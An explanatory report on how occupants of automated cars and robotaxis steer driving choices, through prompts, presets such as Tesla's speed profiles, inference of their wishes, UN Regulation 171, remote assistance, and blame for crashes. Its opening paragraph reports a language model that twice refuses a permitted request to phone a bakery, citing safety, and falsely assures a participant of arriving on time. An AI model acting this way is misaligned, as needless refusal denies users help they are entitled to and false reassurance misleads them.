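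The best outcome in the bakery scenario was to phone the bakery, which no list of manoeuvres would have included. The participant wanted a cake, and a choice between "faster" and "slower" would not have addressed that. But the language model was unreliable even here. It twice refused to make the call because it said phoning while driving was unsafe, and once assured a participant that they would arrive on time. It also took about three seconds to reply. That delay does little harm on the way to a bakery, but a few exchanges at that pace would use up all the time available for a decision behind a cyclist. Negotiation therefore suits choices that can wait, such as the route or the general driving style, better than a single overtake.

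### Inferring wishes without asking

If the car could work out what the occupant wants by observing them, it would not need prompts or menus. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* presents the most detailed recent attempt, Intent2Drive, a system that estimates the occupant's goal, urgency, condition, preferences and tolerance for risk, then chooses a destination and one of three driving styles: aggressive, standard or conservative.

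The researchers collected 1,120 situations from 226 adults through questionnaires and interviews, and added 1,120 artificial variants for training. They tested the system on 240 real situations left out of the training. In 85.4% of them, it chose the driving style that matched the passenger-reviewed label, compared with 60.8% for the same language model without this training. A version that did not first estimate the passenger's state did slightly worse, at 81.3%.

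With the starting numbers, a *p* of 0.854 is above the threshold of 0.825, so the car should follow its inference and not ask. But the margin is small, and the test was probably easier than a real ride because the system read written records instead of watching a passenger. In one record, the description of the situation already includes the passenger's severe motion sickness, nausea and dizziness, which a car would have to detect. Averaged over destination and driving style, accuracy was 51% from the passenger's words alone, 59% with personal details, mood, behaviour and emergencies added, and 83% when the researchers also added the description of the situation. They added it last, so the size of that increase may partly reflect the order.

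In another record, a car could easily misread the passenger's outward signs. A mother is rushing to hospital after a family accident. She sits tensely, taps her fingers and looks anxiously at the traffic, much like the passenger in the earlier example who wanted to go faster. But she is holding a one-month-old baby and says she wants the gentlest possible ride, so the correct label is "conservative". If she had said nothing, asking her would have been well worth the interruption.

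Average accuracy also doesn't show where questions would help. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in four fifths of situations and 50% of the time in the rest, and can tell the two groups apart. Its overall accuracy is 86%, so under a rule based on the average it would never ask. In the uncertain fifth, though, a question has a benefit of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) × 10 = 3.6, which outweighs its burden of 1. Designers should therefore know both how often the system is right and how well it can identify uncertain situations.

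Inferring preferences avoids interrupting occupants with questions, but the car has to observe them continuously, and their speech and behavior in the cabin are sensitive information. The three styles are also coarse. The researchers note that two people who both want "aggressive" driving may disagree about following distances or how often to overtake. They have not yet tested the system with passengers in a car, so it is not known whether people would feel that the car understands them or be uncomfortable being watched.

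Jansen proposes combining most of these methods in a personal software agent that represents the occupant. It would begin with a few questions or a short calibration drive, then observe which manoeuvres the person accepts or overrides, and occasionally ask for quick feedback. The occupant could edit the resulting preferences in words, for example by asking for more assertive driving in light traffic. Jansen argues that people can't keep negotiating individual manoeuvres as traffic fills with automated cars, delivery robots and e-scooters. Jansen's position paper includes no experiment to test this. The argument is strongest for busy city streets, since an occasional question is still manageable on a country road with one cyclist.

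Such an agent would make it harder for occupants to know why the car did something. The car could stay behind the cyclist because of a rule the occupant set, an answer they gave last month, a guess about their mood or a safety limit that no setting can change. Jansen suggests that the car should report which of these was the reason, at least when it does something the occupant didn't expect. Occupants who want a different result next time need to know whether to edit a setting, correct a guess or accept the limit.

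## What cars and robotaxis let occupants decide

The cars and robotaxis on the road in late 2026 are much simpler than the agent Jansen proposes. Drivers of some cars can choose a driving profile and start or cancel individual manoeuvres, while robotaxi riders mainly control the cabin. Some systems still ask before a manoeuvre, but Tesla and the UN's vehicle regulators both allow cars to proceed without asking.

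### Tesla's question before a lane change

Tesla has two driver-assistance systems that can decide when to change lanes. Both are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road. According to *Navigate on Autosteer*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, the older system by default changes lanes only after the driver confirms by pulling a stalk or switching on the indicator.

This is an approval prompt, so the car stays in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. In an earlier version of the system, which Tesla called Navigate on Autopilot, a chime sounded if the driver hadn't answered after three seconds. A driver who kept ignoring a suggestion to move over for an exit would miss the exit, which could add miles to the journey, whereas staying behind a cyclist usually delays the car by a minute or so.

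Tesla owners can let Navigate on Autopilot change lanes without asking for their approval. Tesla introduced this option in a 2019 update, whose release notes appear in Not Tesla App's *Navigate on Autopilot (Beta)*. Digital Trends reported that owners had by then driven 66 million miles with the feature and approved 9 million lane changes, and that these data had made Tesla comfortable with letting the car change lanes by itself. That averages one approval every 7.3 miles, or about every seven minutes at 65 mph. The number of approvals doesn't show how often the car was right, because it leaves out the suggestions that drivers refused or ignored.

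When the car is set not to ask before changing lanes, the owner can have it announce lane changes with a chime, a vibration, both or neither. A driver who chooses neither has to notice the lane change from the indicator or the car's movement before they can object.

The newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets and never asks the driver for approval. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car displays a message when it changes lanes on highways, and the driver can veto the change by cancelling the indicator. A veto offers little protection when the driver is asleep, but a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention, and the car warns drivers who repeatedly look away.

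The driver can also intervene without a prompt. They can switch on the indicator to request a lane change on a multi-lane road or a turn on a city street. If the car fails to move off at a stop sign or traffic light, they can lightly press the accelerator to get it moving, much as participants in *Strong Together* used the "Go" button. Tesla has dropped the prompt but kept reactive control, which takes little extra attention because the driver has to watch the road anyway.

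### Five speed profiles

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also has a preset, which Tesla calls a speed profile. It affects both how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to go faster:

| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
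| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The available profiles vary between countries. When version 14 of the software reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed the first four profiles in order of speed but not Mad Max.

Like those of most named modes, the descriptions cover only part of what the setting might change. None of them mentions cyclists or following distance. A driver can tell from the description of Chill what to expect on a motorway, but not on a two-lane country road, which has no slower lane to use. Besides the profile, the car's speed depends on the posted limit, the surrounding traffic and data from other Teslas.

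Owners who never change the setting get the slowest profile. This default is cautious, and it may also lead more people to choose a profile, since they are likely to notice a car that drives below the speed limit.

Drivers can change the profile at any time with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, so they can use the preset almost like reactive control. Someone stuck behind a tractor could switch to Hurry and see whether the car overtakes. But the car keeps the new profile for the next drive, so the change can affect many later journeys if the driver forgets to switch back.

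The scroll wheel used to set exactly how far the car's maximum speed could differ from the speed limit. According to release notes reposted in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, it now selects a profile, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Drivers can therefore no longer set the maximum speed as precisely.

Another Tesla setting lets the driver choose whether the car parks on arrival or pulls up at the kerb. The choice applies only to that destination, and the car repeats it on the next trip there. A driver could have it park at the office and stop at the kerb outside a school without setting up a rule for either.

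In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max, the fastest profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. The regulator also said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla had recently reposted a social media message praising how the mode weaves through traffic, according to Claims Journal (2025).

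Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These reports concern the whole system, so they don't show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than the other profiles. To compare them, the regulator would need to know which profile each car was using and how many miles drivers cover in each.

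### What UN Regulation 171 allows

Many countries outside the United States approve Level 2 systems under UN Regulation No 171. The regulation sets different rules for manoeuvres the driver starts, those the driver confirms and those the system starts.

When the driver starts a manoeuvre, the car must check that it is safe but doesn't have to ensure that it is legal. UNECE requires the car to have a justifiable reason for proposing a manoeuvre itself. The car must not propose one if it knows that other road users would have to brake unreasonably or get out of the way. After the driver confirms, the car must check that the path is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. Xie and colleagues' results on delayed answers show the need for these checks.

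The original regulation mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their detailed requirements blank. Two sets of amendments have since filled it in:

| Version | Status | Main change for manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since 22 September 2024 | Detailed rules for manoeuvres that the driver starts or confirms |
| 01 series of amendments | Binding since 26 September 2025 | Rules for manoeuvres that the system starts |
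| 02 series of amendments | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet binding in early December | System-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than highways |

A United Nations notice (2025) gives the date for the 01 series and records that no country objected within the six months allowed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary in *UN R171* (2024), the series also lets some systems skip the usual requests to put hands on the wheel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that by November 2025, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to get a hands-off system approved under the regulation.

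GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* confirms the adoption of the 02 series. The session ran from 23 to 26 June, according to the Council of the EU, so another six-month objection period would end in late December at the earliest.

The 02 series matters for the cyclist example because the regulation defines a highway as a road where cyclists are prohibited. Under the original text, a Level 2 car could offer to overtake a cyclist but had to wait for the driver's confirmation. Once the 02 series applies, a suitably approved car could give the driver enough notice to react and then start to overtake unless the driver intervened.

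It is unclear how much evidence supports this change. In discussions reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before extending them. The head of the task force replied that each new series adds uses for the technology and isn't meant to correct safety problems. This reply explains why the amendments came so quickly but doesn't answer the question. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

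The UNECE regulation is stricter about presets for speeding. A driver may set a maximum speed above the local limit, up to the country's highest limit, and the car must display a signal when it exceeds the local limit. But the regulation forbids a setting that makes the car exceed every limit by a fixed amount. If the car enters a zone with a limit below its current maximum speed, it must slow to the new limit, and the driver must decide again whether to go faster.

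The requirement for following distance is milder. A passenger car can meet it either by always displaying the gap setting or by telling the driver, when they first switch the system on during a drive, that the gap is below two seconds. Participants in Trende and colleagues' experiment settled on an average gap of 1.6 seconds, so many of them would have received this reminder, which leaves the chosen gap unchanged.

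### What robotaxi riders can change

A robotaxi has no responsible driver to confirm a manoeuvre, and its riders have less influence over the driving. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has added Google's Gemini assistant to its newest vehicle, the Ojai. Riders can ask the assistant to adjust the temperature, talk about local landmarks or help them practise a language, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*. They can also use the screens to control the climate and media and follow the trip.

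None of these functions affects how the car drives. A rider who thinks the car is too close to a cyclist can tell Gemini, but nothing in the published list suggests that the car would drop back. This could confuse riders, since an assistant that turns down the heating on request may seem able to slow the car down too.

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) found a similar division in China. They interviewed 18 recent robotaxi users and took 22 rides themselves. Sixteen of the participants had used Baidu's Apollo Go, and some had used its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide.

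Robotaxi riders choose a pick-up point and a destination in an app, and can set the air conditioning before the car arrives. On board, they fasten their seat belts and tell the car to start. During the ride, they can open the windows, choose music and the colour of the roof light, contact customer support and, in some cars, use the seat massage. Several participants found the driving too cautious, and participants also commonly complained about the fixed places for getting in and out. Participants asked for ways to customise the driving in future robotaxis, which suggests that they couldn't customise it in the ones they used.

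### Where riders felt in control

Participants named a sense of agency as one of the main advantages of robotaxis, even though they had no say in the driving. Part of this came from controlling the cabin. One participant, who found it awkward to ask human drivers to turn down their music, could just tell the robotaxi to do it. Participants also felt that the car was theirs during the ride. One woman explained that a ride-hailing car belongs to its driver, whereas a robotaxi felt like "the car I ordered", where she could say whatever she wanted.

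The comparison with a human driver probably explains much of this. Taxi passengers never controlled the steering, so they don't lose it when there is no driver, and they gain control of things they previously had to negotiate with the driver. People who switch from driving their own car already control the music and the windows, so they would mainly notice that they no longer decide when to overtake.

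Unlike the placebo joystick in Siebert and colleagues' experiment, cabin controls do what riders expect, but they could still mislead a researcher. If a questionnaire asks robotaxi riders whether they felt in control, a high score may reflect their control over the windows and music. To learn whether riders missed having a say in the driving, the researcher would have to ask about the driving specifically. Some evidently did miss it, since participants gave lack of personal control as one reason for feeling anxious.

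Predictability also mattered, and participants disagreed about whether it was worth the loss of flexibility. One liked the fixed pick-up points, although they gave her less choice than ordinary ride-hailing, because human drivers sometimes phone to move the meeting place at the last minute.

The study can't show how common these views are, because the participants were all between 19 and 29 and Deng and He recruited them through social media and personal contacts. Many also paid much less than they would have for a ride with a human driver, which may have made them more forgiving. Still, they were paying customers in real traffic, unlike most participants in the experiments on prompts and driving styles.

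### What a prompt can assume about the rider

A prompt is useful only if an occupant can answer it. Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that emergency services in Austin, Texas, responded to 99 calls about sleeping riders during Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Without the number of trips, this figure doesn't show what share of riders fall asleep. It also leaves out riders who dozed off but woke on their own or when a Waymo employee spoke to them.

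One rider in Los Angeles fell asleep on a six-minute trip and didn't wake until firefighters opened the door almost an hour after it ended. An employee had spent minutes repeatedly trying to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911. A chime about a cyclist would probably not have woken him either.

Riders may also be too young to drive. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car carrying two 15-year-olds and alerted the police because they were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. A prompt about overtaking could reach passengers like these, and a button press wouldn't show whether their answer was serious. Other riders have had medical emergencies, and at least two have given birth during a ride.

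Some vehicles also make it physically impossible for the rider to take over. On 30 July 2026, US regulators allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years. More than half a million people have already ridden in its vehicles. The four seats face inwards, so two riders face backwards and would have to turn round to judge a gap beside a cyclist ahead.

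The design by Walch and colleagues, in which the car asks the occupant to take over if nobody answers its prompt, can't work in a vehicle without driver controls, such as a Zoox. If riders ignored a question from a Zoox, it would have to continue safely, stop or get help from elsewhere. More vehicles of this kind may follow. In June 2026, UN regulators adopted rules for fully automated vehicles and amended about ninety existing regulations, partly to accommodate designs without driver controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

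### Asking an employee instead

With remote assistance, a robotaxi can prompt a trained employee instead of the occupant. The car sends a request with images of the scene and continues driving or waits somewhere safe. The employee might identify an obstacle or choose between routes the car has found, and the car checks the answer before acting on it. Remote driving, in which the person steers from a distance, would be closer to a takeover.

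A remote assistance employee should be awake while on duty, and the company can train them to understand the vehicle's questions. They can also see through several cameras, while a rider may not be able to see past the seat in front. But network delay makes remote assistance better suited to a stationary obstacle than to a gap in oncoming traffic that closes within seconds.

The company also has to pay employees to answer the questions. Suppose it runs 1,000 robotaxis, each car asks one question an hour, and each answer takes an employee 30 seconds. That adds up to 500 minutes of work every hour, which would keep eight or nine people constantly busy. At six questions an hour, the company would need 50 people. This gives it a strong reason to make the cars ask less often. A company that sends the questions to riders has less reason to do so, because answering takes up the riders' time instead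 of its employees' paid time.

An employee can answer factual questions but usually can't say what the rider wants. If the car can't tell whether the cyclist is about to turn left, the employee can look for an outstretched arm. To learn whether the rider would rather wait, the employee would have to ask over the speakers, and the gap would probably close before they could relay the answer. Carlson and Lung describe remote staff speaking to riders this way and checking on them with interior cameras, but only to see whether they are all right.

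A driving preference saved in the rider's account could fill this gap. The rider would set it once in the app, and every robotaxi they ordered could apply it within the company's safety limits, even if the rider fell asleep. It would also work in a vehicle with no steering wheel. But a group sharing a Zoox might want different driving styles, and the account would hold only the preference of the person who ordered the ride.

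## Responsibility and the interests of other road users

A cyclist has no say in the occupant's preference but may get hurt because of it, whether the occupant gives it during the drive or saves it beforehand. Suppose the car clips a cyclist while overtaking. Under reactive control, the occupant might have tapped "overtake" six seconds earlier. Under preset control, the occupant might have chosen "brisk" in March, and the car overtook in July without asking.

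### What the occupant chose

People generally hold someone responsible for harm to the extent that the person could have foreseen and prevented it. An occupant who approves overtaking a cyclist when prompted seems to meet both conditions, because they could see the cyclist and the road, and the car would have stayed behind if they hadn't tapped the screen. But they had only seconds to decide, and the car determined when the prompt appeared and which options it offered. Participants in the experiments on prompts approved illegal manoeuvres and dangerous overtakes, so a tap is poor evidence that the occupant weighed the risk.

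The occupant's responsibility also depends on whether the car asked about their wishes or about the road. An occupant who wrongly says that the oncoming lane is clear is more responsible than one who only says they are in a hurry.

Choosing a setting before the drive gives the occupant time to think, which can make the choice harder to excuse. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, give an example from the law on unavoidable crashes. A driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians, instead of swerving into one bystander, may have a defence, because the law condemns actively killing someone more than failing to save others. A person who chose the car's behaviour beforehand can't rely on that distinction, because staying on course was as deliberate as swerving would have been.

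People can only be held responsible for consequences they could foresee. An occupant who picks a "brisk" profile described in terms of speed and lane changes hasn't knowingly chosen to pass cyclists more often. Someone who never opened the settings menu has made hardly any choice, and in a shared car another person may have chosen the setting.

### The case for holding the maker responsible

The occupant is less responsible for a crash if the car offers only safe options. Such a car should not overtake when the gap is too small, whatever the occupant tapped or set. If it hits a cyclist while overtaking, either it misjudged the gap or the maker set the safety limit too low, and the occupant could have corrected neither error. The maker also wrote the question, chose the default and fixed the range of settings. Contissa and colleagues want users to make the ethical choices, but they accept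 part of this argument. They would hold both the user and the maker liable if a control lets the user select illegal behaviour.

One objection is that options that pass the car's safety checks still carry some risk. Overtaking may be slightly more dangerous than waiting, for example, and the occupant gains the time. That could justify charging more to insure a car on a brisk setting, but it doesn't make the occupant to blame for a particular crash.

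When an ordinary passenger honestly states a preference, the case for leaving responsibility with the maker seems strong with both prompts and presets. A Level 2 driver, however, remains responsible under UN Regulation 171, and an occupant who invents a medical emergency to make the car hurry should answer for the lie.

### How people divide the blame

The public may see responsibility differently. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020), participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian, then rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. In most stories, one driver drove while another monitored and could override, and either could be a human or a machine.

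In some stories, the car was on a safe course until the monitoring driver mistakenly steered it into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on that driver, and it made little difference whether the driver was a human or a machine.

In other stories, the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants. The machine received less blame when it shared control with a human:

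| Who was driving | Who was monitoring | Blame on the machine, first study | Blame on the machine, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | Not tested |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The size of this effect is uncertain. The gap between human and machine was again about 17 points in the second study, but 10.7 in the fourth and only 2.6 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants. A jury would also hear far more evidence than a short story contains. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, nevertheless warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve carmakers, so regulators might have to set safety standards.

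When an occupant approves an overtake that the car should never have offered, both have made a mistake, like the human and the car in these stories. If people judge the two cases alike, adding a prompt could shift blame from the maker to the occupant without making the car safer. The comparison isn't exact, because the humans in the stories could take over the driving, whereas the occupant only answers a question.

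A car that follows a preset is closer to the fully automated car, which received the most blame. But in an earlier version of the research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) report that participants gave some blame even to occupants who had no part in the decision. They suggest that people may see getting into the car as accepting some responsibility. Choosing an assertive setting would presumably add to this, but the stories didn't include settings.

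### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose a control that makes explicit the occupant's influence over other people's safety. Before a journey, the passenger would choose how the car should act if it couldn't avoid killing someone. The car would protect people outside it in altruistic mode, protect its passengers in egoistic mode, and count all lives equally and minimise deaths in impartial mode.

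One legal argument for letting passengers choose whether the car saves them at someone else's expense rests on the defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who harms another to escape serious danger. A programmer who makes that choice beforehand isn't in danger, so the defence may not apply. The passenger's own life is at stake, so the defence may excuse them from punishment, though they might still owe compensation.

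A finer version of the knob gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the option with the lower result. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.7. The results are:

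- swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30;
- staying on course: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The car stays on course. With equal weights, the results would be 0.25 and 0.35, and the car would swerve. At a weight of 0.95, it would kill the pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be.

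Few occupants will face such a crash, but an ordinary driving style setting can act as a much weaker ethical knob. If, hypothetically, a brisk setting raised the risk of hitting a cyclist from one to two in 10 million overtakes, no occupant would notice, but there would be 100 more collisions in every billion overtakes.

### A choice for everyone together

The main reply to the knob is that society should choose one setting for every car. Personal settings could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The numbers in this table are invented, and show one person's yearly risk of death per million:

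| This person's car | If all other cars are impartial | If all other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 16 |
| Selfish | 8 | 14 |

This person is safer in a car set to put its occupant first, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses that setting, everyone's risk is 14, when it could have been 10. A mandatory impartial setting would prevent this.

Contissa and colleagues cite three online surveys from June 2015. Respondents approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. Most also seemed to dislike the idea of a law requiring impartial cars. Contissa and colleagues therefore worry that a mandatory setting would put people off automated cars, which could lead to more deaths if those cars are safer than human drivers. The surveys are weak evidence for this prediction, since people answered hypothetical questions more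 than a decade ago.

In the dilemma, everyone also benefits some of the time from their own car putting its occupants first. But a child who cycles to school and rarely rides in a car is put at risk by other people's settings and gets almost nothing in return. This is a further reason not to leave the choice to occupants.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that vehicles should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. That might spare designers from ranking lives in a crash, but in everyday driving the planner would still need a minimum distance for passing a cyclist. Whoever picks that distance is trading the cyclist's safety against the occupant's time. A reasonable compromise would be for public rules to set the minimum clearance and the highest acceptable risk, and for occupants to be able to make the car more considerate than the rules require, but not less.

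### The passenger, the cyclist and the double yellow line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, examined a harder version of the cyclist scene with 18 experts on automated vehicles. The passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps its speed for the next 20 minutes. The cyclist ahead is going half as fast as the car. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the other lane. That lane is empty for the moment, but no safe place to pass is in sight.

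Every option is bad for someone. If the car stays behind the cyclist all the way, the journey takes 40 minutes. If it overtakes within its lane, it passes too close to the cyclist. If it crosses the lines, the cyclist has enough room but the car breaks a safety rule.

Only one expert, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said that it should overtake, even across the lines, as long as this was safe. They argued that following for a long time can make the cyclist uneasy, hold up the traffic behind and frustrate the passenger. Others only predicted what would happen, and some of them expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake.

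Although the experts favoured overtaking, it wasn't because they put the passenger first. When 17 of them ranked the interests of the cyclist, the passenger and the policymaker responsible for the lines, 12 put the cyclist first and five the policymaker. Ten put the passenger last. Their reasons were that the cyclist is unprotected and that arriving on time matters less than someone's safety.

None of this shows what cyclists themselves want. The track test with 29 cyclists mentioned earlier partly supports the experts. The study concluded that automated following was safer over short distances but that manual overtaking was preferable over longer ones. Passing close to the cyclists increased both the risk they felt and the measured risk.

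*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) shows the same conflict in a simulation that scored how well the car served the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. The car reached its goal in 35 seconds when it followed the cyclist and in 18 when it overtook, but overtaking temporarily lowered the scores because the car came close to the cyclist and left its lane. Such scores depend on how researchers turn people's reasons into numbers, so they can't establish whether saving 17 seconds justifies overtaking.

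Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should take the practical option, provided it is fully safe. Obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited exceptions may be justified.

It is hard to know when an exception is safe. Solid centre lines may be there because drivers can't see far enough ahead, in which case a lane that looks empty may not be. A prompt would make this worse by asking an occupant who is late for a meeting whether to break a rule that protects other people. It would be better to change the rule for everyone. One expert said that British law already lets drivers cross the lines to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Where the law allows it, a car could offer the overtake as an option.

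### Solutions that move the harm

Rules about responsibility can themselves create problems. In *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026) had 12 researchers play designers and policymakers in a two-hour workshop. The participants invented deliberately far-fetched stories about people and automated vehicles, proposed solutions to the conflicts in them, and then looked for flaws in each other's proposals.

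One group imagined a corrupt police officer who delays his patrol car's software updates to hide his misconduct. The policymakers proposed giving each car a vetted operator responsible for keeping it updated. The designers responded with a hand scan, which exposed the weakness of the policy because the scan would confirm that the right person was in the car but not whether they were still behaving properly. A preset has a similar weakness, since a record that someone chose "brisk" in March doesn't show that they still wanted it in July, or were even in the car then.

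The other group wanted to reward makers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. The designers added a button that let users hide conflicts by switching off the recording. The policymakers then made detection compulsory, which raised concerns about consent and state surveillance. Records of prompts and answers would pose the same problem. They could protect occupants from unfair blame, but they would also document what occupants did in the car.

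Yu and colleagues conclude that the proposals tended to shift harm to other people or to a later time instead of removing it. The participants were all researchers in human-computer interaction, so the workshop is better evidence of loopholes than of which policies would work.

### When the occupants disagree

The ethical knob lets one person choose for everyone in the car. Contissa and colleagues multiply the weighted risk to each passenger by the number of passengers, with the same weight for all of them. Someone who selects altruistic mode therefore also accepts the risk on behalf of any friends or children in the car. Contissa and colleagues suggest that a driver might change the setting with a child on board, but a teenager or another adult might want a say too.

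In everyday driving, the car needs a way to combine several people's preferences. In the earlier cyclist example, the car overtakes if the weight on delay is above 0.05. Suppose three occupants have weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The average is about 0.047, so the car waits, as two of the three would like. But if the person in a hurry claims a weight of 0.12, the average rises to 0.06 and the car overtakes. Using the middle value avoids this, because it stays at 0.04 however much that person exaggerates. However, it also stays at 0.04 when that person has a genuine emergency.

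Majority rule seems wrong for settings that can frighten passengers or make them sick. Two people who enjoy fast bends shouldn't be able to outvote a third who is about to vomit. The car could instead follow the gentlest limit that any passenger sets for swerving and braking, and use the middle of the passengers' preferences only for delay. One very cautious passenger would then slow everyone down, but a late arrival is usually easier to put up with than a frightening ride.

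Prompts make disagreements between occupants harder to resolve. If one person taps "overtake" and another taps "stay behind", they have a few seconds to agree before the gap closes. The simplest rule is that any objection keeps the car behind the cyclist, since that is already the fallback. A group that chooses its settings before leaving has time to talk, and can find out then that one of them gets carsick.
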